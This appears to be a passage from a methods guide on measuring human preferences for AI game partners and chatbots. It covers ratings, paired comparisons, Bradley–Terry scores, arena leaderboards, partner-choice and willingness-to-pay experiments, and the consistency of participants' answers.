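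A model based on the logs predicted 62% of choices, compared with 50% for guessing. A model based on the eight ratings predicted 84% with few targets and 81% with many. The ratings evidently contained information that the logs did not, but part of their advantage may come from the procedure, because participants chose an agent immediately after rating both. Someone who has just rated one agent as more fun is likely to choose it to be consistent.

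When agents' scores and participants' experience of them disagree, researchers should first check that the task is hard enough to separate the agents and that the rating scale is reliable. If the scale's alpha is low, an apparent lack of preference may be noise. Researchers can then split the results by participants' experience level to see whether one group accounts for the disagreement. They may also find a specific habit in the logs, such as stealing targets, that developers can fix without making the agent weaker. That habit is almost the only difference between the Omit and Ignorant agents.

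If performance and participants' experience still favor different agents, researchers should report both results instead of averaging them, because the average depends on how much weight they give each. They can still rule out any agent that another one beats on both measures. Choosing among the rest depends on what the agent is for. In a game that people play for fun, a much better experience may justify a slightly lower score. In an emergency, a team may reasonably accept an annoying partner that saves more people.

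Researchers who need to name a winner should set the rule for choosing it before they collect data. They could, for example, exclude every agent whose average team score is more than 5% below the best and then choose the remaining agent that participants like most. Without such a rule, they can pick whichever measure favours their own agent after seeing the results.

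## Asking for preferences: ratings, paired comparisons and rankings

Researchers can find out which agent people prefer by asking participants to rate each agent on a scale, choose between two agents (a paired comparison) or put several in order (a ranking). Suppose a participant thinks that agent A is excellent, B and C are equally decent, and D is useless. The table shows how each format records that opinion.

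| Format | The participant's answers | What the answers leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 1 to 7 | A 7, B 5, C 5, D 1 | What this person means by a 5 |
| Paired comparisons | A over B, C and D; B and C over D; B and C tied | Whether any of the agents is good |
| Ranking | A, B, C, D | That B and C were equal, and whether any of the agents is good |

### What each format records

A seven-point rating has seven possible values, a paired comparison has two (three with a tie), and a ranking of four agents has 24. In practice, people use only part of a rating scale. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), people rated a language model's answers from 1 to 7, and about 80% of the answers scored above 4. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) points out that top scores then cluster at the end of the scale, so ratings separate good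 from bad but do little to order the best.

People also differ in how strictly they rate, and one person's standard can drift during a session. Someone who gives the first agent a 6 on a 7-point scale and then sees a far better one can rate it only one point higher. If every participant rates every agent, researchers can subtract each person's average from their ratings, which removes the difference between strict and generous raters. This does not remove drift, so researchers still have to vary the order of the agents.

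Paired comparisons avoid the scale altogether, but 90% of people may choose A over B whether both agents are excellent or both are unusable.

Ranking four agents produces six pairwise comparisons. These all come from a single judgement, so researchers who count them as six independent answers will overstate their precision. A participant who cannot tell two of the agents apart must still rank one above the other, and may favour the one they tried last. If everyone tried the agents in the same order, the results would then show a preference that no participant has.

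Memory matters more in co-play studies than in studies of text, because participants cannot reread a game. If games last four minutes, participants who rate each agent straight after play only have to remember the game they just finished, and those who compare two agents also have to remember one that ended a few minutes earlier. Participants who rank eight agents at the end of the session have to remember games from as long as nearly half an hour earlier. The software can help by showing participants their ranking so far and asking where the newest agent belongs.

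A tie option shows how many people have no preference, but researchers must then decide how to count the ties. Suppose 40 people choose A, 20 choose B and 40 call it a tie. If each tie counts as half a win for both agents, A's win rate is 60%, which is a lead of 70 points on the Elo scale. If the researchers drop the ties, A's win rate is 67% and its lead is 120 points. Researchers should choose the method in advance and report the number of ties.

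### From choices to scores: the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model turns paired comparisons into one score per agent. If agents A and B have scores s_A and s_B, the probability that a participant chooses A is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. Both odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so each score gap is the natural logarithm of 1.5, or 0.405. If C's score is 0, B's is 0.405 and A's is 0.811. The model then predicts that people will choose A over C 1/(1 + e^(−0.811)) = 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

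The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave them unchanged, so you can't tell from its score whether an agent is good. The public voting site Chatbot Arena sets its scale by giving one model, Mixtral-8x7B, a fixed score of 1,114.

The comparisons also have to link all the agents. If participants compare agents only within two separate groups of five, the two groups' scores have no common scale.

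### Cycles and groups that disagree

The model assumes that one ordering can describe everyone's choices. Suppose 100 people compare each pair of agents A, B and C, and 60 choose A over B, 60 choose B over C, and 60 choose C over A. Each agent wins 100 of its 200 comparisons, so the model gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Readers who see only the scores will think that people have no preference, although a clear majority preferred one agent in each pair.

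Researchers can detect this by comparing the predicted percentages with the observed ones. Here, they differ by ten points for every pair. If the model is correct and the answers are independent, differences this large would occur in about one in 2,000 studies.

A cycle can appear in the pooled preferences even if every participant is consistent. Suppose a third of participants rank three agents A > B > C, another third B > C > A, and the rest C > A > B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No single ranking represents the whole sample, so the researchers have to describe the groups separately.

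Researchers can check whether individuals are consistent by having each person compare all three pairs. Someone who answers at random, without ties, will produce a cycle 25% of the time. Rankings cannot reveal this inconsistency because a ranking cannot contain a cycle.

An overall result can also hide disagreement when participants compare just two agents. Suppose 80% of 60 beginners choose A, but only 10% of 40 experts do. A wins 52% of the votes overall, which looks like indifference. With 40 beginners and 60 experts, A would win only 38%. Before reporting an overall winner, researchers should check whether preferences differ between groups, as they did by experience in the 2021 Hanabi study.

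### When ratings and comparisons disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover collected both ratings and paired comparisons for the same 500 pairs of answers. They turned the ratings into choices, so that an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4. The two formats gave different results for 59% of the pairs.

That figure overstates the conflict. The two formats produced opposite winners in only 14% of the pairs. In another 45%, one produced a tie and the other a winner. Different people did each task, 13 for the ratings and 13 for the comparisons, so some of the disagreement is between people. Even within the comparison task, one person's choices matched the majority of three others only about 63% of the time, counting a tie on just one side as half a match.

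Bansal and colleagues also tried a mixed format in which people saw two answers together and rated each from 1 to 7. The results differed from the separate ratings for 58% of the pairs, although both formats used the same scale. They suggest that people attend to different qualities when they see answers side by side. In one example, people who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated them separately marked the dense answer down for not following the instructions.

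The format also affected which system looked better. The researchers built two improved versions of a language model, one using ratings and one using comparisons. When people compared outputs, the comparison-based version improved on the original model's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-based version by 5.3. When people rated outputs, the comparison-based version improved on it by 4.3 points and the rating-based version by 5.0. A study that used only ratings would have found almost no difference between the two versions.

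Later work suggests that much of this inconsistency arises because the outputs are hard to tell apart. Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Compare without Despair*, showed people five pairs of summaries of each news article, all from the same two models. Raters consistently chose the same model only 46% of the time, but were more consistent when the models' outputs were easier to tell apart. This fits the 2023 data, where pairs with conflicting results had received closer ratings than pairs with matching results.

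Ghosh and colleagues used only comparisons, so their study cannot show how much the format affects people's answers. Researchers could measure this by having the same people answer in both formats and repeat some comparisons. If ratings and comparisons disagree on 40% of pairs, but repeated comparisons disagree with the original ones on 30%, only the extra ten percentage points are evidence that the format matters. In co-play studies, some of the inconsistency will come from the games, because the same agent can play well in one round and badly in the next.

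### Rating first and comparing later

Researchers can combine ratings with paired comparisons. Fageot and colleagues do this by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of middling quality, so that both kinds of answer feed into the same scores. In simulations with 100 items, the mixture was usually no better than comparisons alone. It helped when the order of the best items mattered most and the researchers used early ratings to decide which items to compare. In the clearest case, where a comparison took eight times as much effort as a rating, a measure of accuracy that gives extra weight to the best items rose from about 0.6 with either format alone to over 0.9 with both. That simulation allowed for as much effort as 100,000 ratings would take, far more than a typical study could manage.

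In October 2026, Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, introduced a method for smaller budgets. It picks the best few candidates from a large set, using thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and paired comparisons. The algorithm works in steps:

1. It estimates each candidate's quality and how uncertain that estimate is.
2. It sets a cut-off so that the expected number of candidates above it is about the number to select.
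3. For every rating or comparison it could request next, it calculates how much the answer should reduce the expected cost of putting candidates on the wrong side of the cut-off.
4. It requests the one with the largest reduction for its price, updates the estimates and starts again.

Near the end of the budget, the algorithm switches to a simpler rule and requests the answer most likely to improve the final selection immediately. In a typical run, it first collects ratings for all the candidates, then concentrates on the promising ones, and finally requests comparisons between those near the cut-off.

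Goldberger and Rudi tested the method in simulations with 10 to 160 candidates. Ratings were correct 75% of the time and cost one unit, while comparisons were correct 85% of the time and cost two or three. The budget was four units per candidate. They measured how much quality was lost by selecting the wrong candidates:

| Alternative | Loss relative to the full method |
|---|---|
| Ratings only | 1.34 to 15.9 times as large |
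| Comparisons only, at two units each | About the same |
| Ratings for half the budget, then comparisons | Larger in 22 of 24 settings, by up to 29% |

Ratings became more useful when comparisons were more expensive. Raising the price of a comparison from two units to three increased the loss by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone, but by only 43% to 88% with the full method.

The fixed half-and-half schedule did well enough to be a sensible choice for a team that wants a simple method. With 40 agents and a budget of 160 units, it allows an average of two ratings per agent, then 26 comparisons at three units each. Comparing every pair once would take 780 comparisons.

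The simulations assumed that every candidate has one true quality. Some simulated evaluators were more accurate or stricter than others, but all wanted the same things from an agent, so the results do not cover cyclic preferences or groups that prefer different agents. The method also works best when each answer can guide the next request. Collecting answers in four large batches increased the loss by 31% to 145%, while 32 small batches increased it by 5% to 8%. This matters for co-play studies, where many people often take part at once.

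In co-play studies, participants spend most of their time playing rather than answering questions. Someone who has just played with two agents can rate both and choose between them in less than a minute, so researchers may as well collect both the ratings and the choice. They can save more time by having early participants play with all the agents and later ones with only the leading agents.

### Public voting arenas

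The best-known large collection of paired comparisons comes from Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed language models, and vote for one or declare a tie. The site turns the votes into Bradley–Terry scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models.

Voters choose whether to take part and what to ask, so the ranking reflects their preferences on their own questions. Common topics include poetry and film recommendations, where there is often no correct answer. Someone choosing a model to handle refunds would learn little from these votes.

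Style and length can win votes without making an answer more useful. Suppose two models are equally good, but voters pick the longer answer 60% of the time. A model that writes the longer answer in 80% of contests will win 56% of them, a lead of about 42 Elo points. Researchers can estimate this effect by adding the difference in length to the Bradley–Terry model as a predictor. But if people prefer longer answers because they explain more, adjusting for length removes a real advantage.

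Length does not always affect which answer people prefer. In the 2023 study, preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, though a length limit kept all the answers short.

Developers can also tune a model to appeal to voters. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model that differed from the one it released. The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the customized model's contests, added the released version and changed their rules.

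*Selective submission* lets a developer test many versions and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues found 27 unreleased Meta models on the site before the Llama 4 release. To see how much luck could contribute, they entered one model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about ±20 points, so chance easily explains the gap. With that margin, the best of ten identical entries would score about 16 points too high on average.

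Some developers also got far more data than others. Google's models received about 19% of it and OpenAI's about 20%, while 41 fully open-source models together received 9%. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test resembling the site's questions, but brought little benefit on other tasks. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the experiment with identical entries is easy for others to repeat.

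*A few votes can decide first place.* In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. In an older set of 57,477 votes, removing two was enough to swap first and second place, both held by versions of GPT-4. In both votes, the version in second place had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Such upsets affect a score strongly because they are very unlikely under the Bradley–Terry model.

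This was a worst-case search, and removing two votes at random would almost never matter. The result mainly shows that the top two models were nearly tied. Similarly, removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team in an NBA ranking. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, was much more robust, and changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. It compared only six models, so wider gaps between them may partly explain this. Huang and colleagues recommend asking voters how confident they are, using questions that separate the models better and improving the quality of the votes.

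The operators have made several fixes. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they promised to state that every developer may test several versions before release, and to mark retired models clearly. They also argued that the bias from selecting the best version "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the score of a model tested before release is preliminary until the model receives enough votes after release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026) adds that the ranking software and part of the data are public, and that only generally available models can appear on the leaderboard.

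New votes correct for luck, but more slowly if the old votes still count. If 3,000 votes from the selected version were 16 points too favourable and were combined with 9,000 new ones, about 4 points of bias would remain. New votes cannot remove the advantage of having picked the version that Arena's visitors like best. That version's score may accurately measure their taste but be weak evidence of how it will do elsewhere.

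Arena also publishes measures based on agents' behaviour. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes an October 2026 change to a score for how reliably models use the command line, which now counts failed commands per call. Many models moved when the definition changed, so objective measures also depend on choices that the operators need to explain.

### Choosing a format

Rankings are most useful when a participant has tried three to five agents in one session. To decide whether to release an agent, researchers need an absolute standard. They can label the points on a rating scale in concrete terms, such as "I would stop using this agent", or include an agent of known quality for comparison.

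| Decision | What to ask | How to decide | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two agents do people prefer? | A rating after each game, then a choice between the two with a tie option | Compare the share choosing each agent, and report ties and major groups separately | The preferred agent may still be poor, so check its ratings |
| Which of ten agents is best? | A rating of every agent, then paired comparisons of the top three or four | Use the ratings to pick finalists and the Bradley–Terry model to order them | A few unlucky ratings can eliminate a good agent, so keep close contenders |
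| Is this agent good enough to release? | A rating against a described standard, or "Would you use this agent for this task?", plus a comparison with the agent now in use | Require a minimum share of favourable answers, fixed before the study | Beating a weak agent does not make the new one good enough |

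## Testing whether a stated preference holds up

Ratings, paired comparisons and rankings all record stated preferences, which are the preferences participants report when asked. The answer usually has no consequences for participants, so they can be polite, guess what the researcher hopes to hear or pick any answer. Researchers can check whether people act on the preference when they have to give something up to do so. They can also ask again, in a different order or in different words, and see whether the answer changes.

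People can state the same preference consistently but choose differently when money is at stake. For example, someone may say every time that they prefer an agent that asks before acting, then switch to a faster one when their bonus depends on it. Choices made with money at stake can also be inconsistent, as when someone pays to play with agent A today and with agent B tomorrow.

### The Coins experiments

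A choice reveals a preference when it has consequences for the person making it. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) used partner choice, a method from biology and behavioural economics, to test agents this way. After playing with an agent, participants decided whether to play with it again or play alone.

Their game, Coins, takes place in a small room where coins of two colours keep appearing. Each of the two players has one of the colours. A player earns points for any coin, but taking a coin of the other player's colour leaves the other player worse off than if they had picked it up themselves. McKee and colleagues used two sets of payoffs:

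| Coin picked up | Original payoffs | Shifted payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Player's own colour | Player +1, other player 0 | Player +3, other player +2 |
| Other player's colour | Player +1, other player −2 | Player +3, other player 0 |

In the short term, a player always gains by taking any available coin, but the pair does best if each player takes only coins of their own colour.

The researchers trained agents to maximize (own points × cos θ) + (partner's points × sin θ). The selfish agents had θ = 0°, so only their own points counted. The prosocial agents had θ = 45°, which gives both players' points equal weight. Each type had a steady version and a clumsy version, which had a 50% chance of making a random move at every step. The researchers expected people to see the prosocial agents as warm and the steady ones as competent.

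They ran three experiments, all with one-minute games and a bonus for points:

| Experiment | Participants | Payoffs | Agents per person | Rated games per person | Preference question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | Original | 4 | 12 | Which of the last two partners do you prefer? |
| 2 | 99 | Shifted | 4 | 12 | Which of the last two partners do you prefer? |
| 3 | 301 | Shifted | 1 | 1 | Play the next game with this partner or alone? |

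After every rated game, participants scored the agent on five-point scales for how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent it seemed. The researchers combined the first two scores into a measure of warmth and the other two into a measure of competence.

In experiments 1 and 2, people preferred the agents they saw as warmer. Between two equally warm agents, they tended to prefer the one that seemed less competent, which the researchers had not expected. One participant felt "anger and hatred" towards a selfish agent, while others felt guilty about taking coins from the prosocial ones.

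Warmth also predicted the choice in experiment 3. Each extra point of warmth multiplied the odds of playing with the agent again by 2.10 (95% confidence interval 1.69 to 2.65). If half of the people who gave an agent a particular warmth score played with it again, about 68% of those who rated it one point higher would too. Competence did not predict the choice (p = 0.88).

McKee and colleagues then compared how well different kinds of information predicted the choice. On a measure of fit where higher is better, ratings of warmth and competence reached 0.24, knowing which agent the person had met reached 0.19, and the person's score reached 0.10. In a model that combined everything, the score still helped predict the choice, but less than warmth did.

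Two details of the design favoured the ratings over the score. As in *Human-AI Collaboration*, participants rated the agent just before they chose, which may have influenced the choice. They also never saw their total score during play, only the three most recent coin pickups, so some may have ignored the score because they didn't know it.

### What else changed, and what playing alone was worth

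The researchers meant to change one thing at a time. They shifted the payoffs in experiment 2, because people react more strongly to losses than to equal gains, and introduced the real choice in experiment 3. But experiment 3 also gave each person one agent instead of four, and one rated game instead of 12. Competence may have stopped mattering because the choice was real, because people had no other agent to compare with, or because one minute was too short to judge it.

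The question also changed, from which of two agents participants preferred to whether they wanted a particular agent or none. No participant answered both questions, so the experiments cannot show whether individuals act on their stated preferences. McKee and colleagues conclude that stated preferences are not entirely "cheap talk", because warmth predicted both kinds of preference. This is reasonable evidence that similar impressions underlie both answers.

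In a cleaner test, researchers would introduce every participant to the same two agents and then ask which one they prefer. Before participants answer, the researchers would tell a randomly chosen half that they will play the last game with the agent they pick. Any systematic difference between the two groups' answers would then come from knowing that their choice had a consequence.

How much a person can earn by playing alone also affects the choice. With the settings used, a game of Coins produces about 18 coins, half in each colour. Under the shifted payoffs, a person who collects all of them alone earns 54 points. With a prosocial agent, if both players take only their own colour, the person earns 9 × 3 + 9 × 2 = 45 points. With a selfish agent that gets half the coins of each colour, the person earns about 36. Anyone quick enough to collect nearly every coin would therefore earn less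 with a partner, even a prosocial one, than alone.

This makes choosing to play with the agent again stronger evidence of liking it, provided that people understood that doing so meant earning fewer coins. They may not have, because they had played alone only in a short practice game that ended after five coins. Choosing to play alone is more ambiguous, because it could reflect dislike of the agent or a wish for more coins.

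Researchers can separate these motives by varying the pay for playing alone. Suppose they randomly offer people 0, 10 or 20 extra points to do so. If they estimate from the choices that half of the people who met agent A would play alone for 5 extra points, compared with 15 for agent B, then B is worth about 10 points more than A. Nobody can play Hanabi alone, so the alternative there could be a familiar agent or a different paid task.

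### Later tests of what people choose

In *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025), 116 people played Overcooked and earned a bonus for every dish. In each kitchen, they played three rounds with each of three versions of the same agent, then chose one version for a final round. With the controllable version, they could encourage or discourage the agent from delivering dishes and from putting onions in the pot. The fixed version showed its settings but did not let people change them, and the hidden version showed no settings.

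People were most likely to choose the controllable version in all five kitchens, after adjustment for score. Nobody could play alone, so this shows which version people liked best but not whether they wanted an AI partner at all.

In three of the kitchens, people tended to choose settings for that last round that encouraged one behaviour and discouraged the other, although different settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez read this as a sign that people sometimes value predictability over points. But after only three rounds with the controllable version, participants may not have known which settings scored best.

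Behaviour that researchers only observe is harder to interpret than a choice they set up. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four chatbots side by side about each of four topics. Their ratings and later rankings gave the same favourite in 68.8% of cases, and their ratings agreed with what they said they would pay in 72.3% of cases. But these stated favourites matched the chatbot that people wrote to first, or wrote to most, only about 30–39% of the time, compared with about 25% expected by chance.

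People may still have reported their preferences accurately. They chose which chatbot to write to first after reading one answer from each, and they may have written more to a chatbot that misunderstood them. Before treating a behaviour as a revealed preference, researchers need a reason to think that people do more of it when they like the agent.

### Willingness to pay

A choice between agents shows which one a person prefers but not by how much. Researchers often use the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure (1964) to measure in money how strong a preference is.

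Suppose a participant has £1 to spend and will play the last game with agent B unless they buy the right to play with agent A. They bid the most they would pay, and the computer draws a price between 0p and 100p at random. If the price is no higher than the bid, the participant pays the drawn price rather than the bid and plays with A. If the price is higher, they keep the whole £1 and play with B.

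Suppose that playing with A instead of B is really worth 40p to this person:

| Bid | If the price is 30p | If the price is 50p | Average gain over all prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20p | Plays with B and misses a gain of 10p | Plays with B | 6p |
| 40p | Plays with A and gains 10p | Plays with B | 8p |
| 60p | Plays with A and gains 10p | Plays with A and loses 10p | 6p |

An honest bid is best because the bid decides only whether the person buys, while chance sets the price. But the incentive to bid carefully is weak, because a bid that is 20p too high or too low costs the person just 2p on average.

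In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) used bids with real payments to test whether people value human involvement in making a product. Participants designed simple computer games with the help of an AI coding agent, and an AI designed others on its own. Other participants bid to play one of the new games for at least a minute instead of the basic game it came from. In the first study, they bid $0.47 on average for games designed by the AI alone and $0.37 for games that a person had helped design.

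The researchers also told some bidders whether a person or an AI had designed each game. If people wanted to support human work, this should have reduced the AI's lead. Across the studies, the lead was 6.8 cents when bidders were not told and 6.0 cents when they were, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.79). Bidders who were not told could not guess the designer, so prior knowledge in that group does not explain why the two leads were similar.

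A bid can reflect how the bidder feels about whoever gets the money. In that market, bids went to the human designer as a bonus, so people might have bid more out of generosity. To check this, Conlon and Schwardmann told one group that their bids would pay the designer and another that they would not, and found no difference between the groups.

What a bid measures also depends on what the bidder is buying. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people bid for the chance to use an AI tool on a task that paid $0.50 if they succeeded. Someone who cares only about the expected payment would bid $0.25 if they thought they had a 50% chance of success, even if they hated using the tool.

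### When bids mislead

Many people don't understand the procedure. Späth (2023), in *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method*, tested a selling version in which the right answer was known. Each of the 150 participants owned a virtual object they could exchange for a fixed number of tokens, and stated the lowest price they would sell it for. If the object was worth 60 tokens, the best answer was 60 or 61, but only 13.3% of participants gave it. For an object worth 30 tokens, only 5.3% gave the best answer.

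On average, people asked for 73 tokens for the more valuable object and 54 for the other. The order was right, so Späth recommends the procedure for comparing goods but not for finding the exact value of one. However, the average answers differed by only 19 tokens, when the true difference was 30. A team that finds a 10p gap between two agents can therefore say which one people value more, but should be cautious about the size of the gap.

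The instructions in that experiment were short and had no examples, and people who spent longer reading them were more likely to answer correctly. Späth also cites a field experiment in Uganda in which about 86% of bids were rational. Researchers can therefore start with a practice item of known value, such as a 50p voucher, and explain the procedure again to anyone who does not bid 50p for it.

The procedure also fails to serve its purpose if nobody has to pay. In *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), participants could bid up to $15 for access to their preferred language model, but the researchers did not carry out the purchases and call the bids hypothetical or weakly incentivized. The bids in *PRISM-X*, for a weekly chatbot subscription, were also hypothetical. They produced the same ranking of the four chatbots as the ratings, which is useful as a second way of asking, but the bids are still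 stated preferences.

Finally, a bid cannot go below zero. If participants can only bid for agent A, a person who finds A slightly worse than B and a person who strongly dislikes A will both bid 0p. Researchers should first ask which agent the participant prefers, then have them bid for that one.

### When there may be no preference to find

People answer questions even when they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question at different times gave almost unrelated answers. Researchers call an answer without an opinion behind it a non-attitude. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the same problem affects the ratings that developers use to train language models. They distinguish non-attitudes from preferences that people construct on the spot, from differences in how people read the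 question, and from stable preferences. In a co-play study, these could look like this:

| What lies behind the answer | Example | How it shows | What researchers can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Both agents seemed the same, and the participant picks A to move on | Repeated answers agree about half the time | Offer a "no preference" option |
| Constructed preference | The participant likes A's speed and B's manners, and the answer depends on which comes to mind | The answer changes with the wording or the previous question | Ask about speed and manners separately |
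| Different reading | One person takes "better partner" to mean more skilled, another to mean nicer | Each person is consistent, but they explain their answers differently | Interview a few people and reword the question |
| Stable preference | The participant dislikes partners that get in the way | The answer stays the same and predicts later choices | Count it as a preference |

Ghafouri and colleagues found people who gave the same reply different scores in PRISM, the collection of chatbot ratings that *PRISM-X* builds on. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Those scores don't seem to reflect any preference. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That looks more like a constructed preference, because the answer could seem balanced one moment and evasive the next.

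Researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as confusion about the task and one as a real but unsettled view. These figures are weak evidence of how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent ratings and inferred the cause of each from its content.

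Wording mattered in the second dataset, PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a request to an AI would be. For three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. However, at least one pair was not equivalent, because one request asked which degrees are common among Goldman Sachs executives and the other asked where the chief executive had studied.

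Asking participants the same question more than once cannot show whether they interpret it differently from one another. If one participant always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "comforting", both will appear reliable. Averaging their answers would mix two qualities that may favour different agents.

Some preferences appear to last. Kirk and colleagues showed people what they had written two years earlier about how they wanted AI to behave, and 92% agreed that it still described their preferences. This test was easy to pass because agreeing with your own words takes less effort than writing them again. When people could edit their statements, 47% did, mostly making small changes.

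### Should researchers remove inconsistent people?

Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms. They split the raters at the median of an inconsistency measure, then simulated panels of five and recorded whether most members rated each request above 50 out of 100 for harm. Removing the inconsistent half flipped the majority label for 18.6% of the requests. The inconsistent raters also rated harm 13.2 points lower on average, so their answers did not just add random noise around the same average.

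The result shows that the choice of raters matters, but it is weaker evidence that the removed ratings were worthless. The researchers measured inconsistency by comparing how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied in random groups of requests, rather than by repeating questions. A person who separates mild privacy requests from serious ones can look inconsistent on this measure, while someone who rates them all 90 looks consistent. This could partly explain the difference in harshness.

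The researchers report that the labels of 17 requests flipped when they kept only the consistent raters, and 11 flipped when they kept only the inconsistent ones. A useful comparison would be the number that flip after removing a random half of the raters.

Critics of filtering also point out that inconsistent answers can still carry information. Suppose every participant in a study chooses agent A 55% of the time. If they answer twice, independently, they will give the same answer both times only 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²), barely more than the 50% expected from coin flips. Yet the average of a few thousand such answers would clearly show the preference for A.

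Removing participants who change their answer when asked again can exaggerate a weak preference. Suppose every participant has a 75% chance of choosing A each time they are asked. Only 62.5% would give the same answer twice, so the study would discard more than a third of its participants. Of those who remain, 90% would have chosen A, so the study would overstate the true figure of 75%.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who chooses A in 75% of situations has a weak preference worth counting. They object to treating it the same as an answer that reflects no preference, or one that depends on which agent came first. They also acknowledge that nobody has shown whether filtering by their measures leads to better-trained models.

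Filtering out inconsistent participants may also remove future users of the agent. In PluriHarms, age, income, politics and other traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so filtering would not have removed one obvious group, but it would have removed many of the more lenient views. Researchers should keep inconsistent participants' answers in the main result unless there is separate evidence that they were not paying attention, and report how the result changes without them.

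### A procedure for checking preferences

Suppose 120 people compare two agents, and each comparison takes two four-minute games. Researchers can build most of the checks into the session:

1. *Repeat the comparison.* Ghafouri and colleagues suggest 15 to 20 repeated items per person, with at least 20 other items in between. That works for short texts, but 15 repeated comparisons here would take two hours. One repeat per person is enough to estimate consistency for the whole group. If 84 of the 120 people (70%) give the same answer twice, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. The agents should have new neutral names the second time, and the instructions should say that partners may reappear.
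2. *Swap the order.* Half of the participants should meet A first, and everyone should meet the agents in the opposite order in the repeat. Suppose 70% choose A when it comes last but only 50% when it comes first. The average is 60%, and a study that used only one order would have found either a strong preference or none. *Human-AI Collaboration* also allows for this in its analysis, with a term for any general tendency to favour the first agent.
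3. *Change the wording.* Half of the participants could read "Which partner would you choose for another game?" and the others "Which partner would you rather play with next time?". "Who was the better partner?" is not equivalent, because it could refer to skill. Giving different wordings to different people takes no extra time.
4. *Offer a way out.* "I liked them equally" and "I can't tell" should be separate options, because the first is an opinion and the second is not. If many people choose "I can't tell", they probably need longer games or a clearer question.
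5. *Add a consequence.* Participants can play one more game with the partner they chose, or bid for it.

A person may change their answer in the repeat because the agent played worse the second time, rather than because they were unsure. To check this, researchers can show some people recordings of the same two games twice. If their answers change much less often than when the agents play new games, most of the inconsistency came from differences between the games.

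Researchers should also decide in advance what counts as a change. On a five-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues treat a difference of one point as consistent, two as borderline and three or more as inconsistent.

### Checking for demand effects

Participants may change their answers because they have guessed what the researcher hopes to find, which is called a demand effect. Repeating the question will not reveal it, because someone who has guessed that the team built agent A can favour A each time.

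To see how easily participants are swayed, researchers can tell half of them, chosen at random, the true hypothesis, for example that the team expects people to prefer A. Suppose 62% of the uninformed group and 65% of the informed group choose A, a difference of 3 points. Being told the hypothesis should affect people at least as much as vaguely suspecting it, so a demand effect is unlikely to explain all of the 12 points by which the uninformed group's 62% exceeds an even split.

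This reasoning fails if most of the uninformed group had already guessed the hypothesis, because telling people what they already know changes nothing. Researchers should therefore ask everyone at the end what they thought the study was about. The check also needs large groups. With 60 people in each, the margin of error on the difference is about 17 percentage points either way, so the check would detect only a very large effect.

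McKee and colleagues used partner choice partly because real stakes make it more expensive for participants to please the researcher. Small stakes may not be enough, though, because some participants will happily give up 4p to help the researchers by choosing their agent.

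## Who takes part and who drops out

Participants may express the same preference when asked repeatedly and when their choices have real stakes, yet other kinds of people may not share it. Researchers recruit from a pool, such as a university list or an online platform, and some recruits leave before the end. Either the choice of pool or the loss of participants can change the result.

### How the pool changes a result

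In this invented example, four groups of people play with the same two agents:

| Participants | Score with agent A | Score with agent B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 100 | 90 | A ahead by 10 |
| Online workers | 80 | 70 | A ahead by 10 |
| Hobby players | 130 | 128 | A ahead by 2 |
| Experts | 140 | 150 | B ahead by 10 |

Students score higher than online workers, but A leads by 10 points in both groups, so the difference in scores doesn't affect the comparison. Hobby players also do better with A, but by much less than students do, so the researchers would have to limit their claim about the size of the lead to people like the students. Experts do worse with A, so a general claim that A is the better partner would be false, even though it is true for students.

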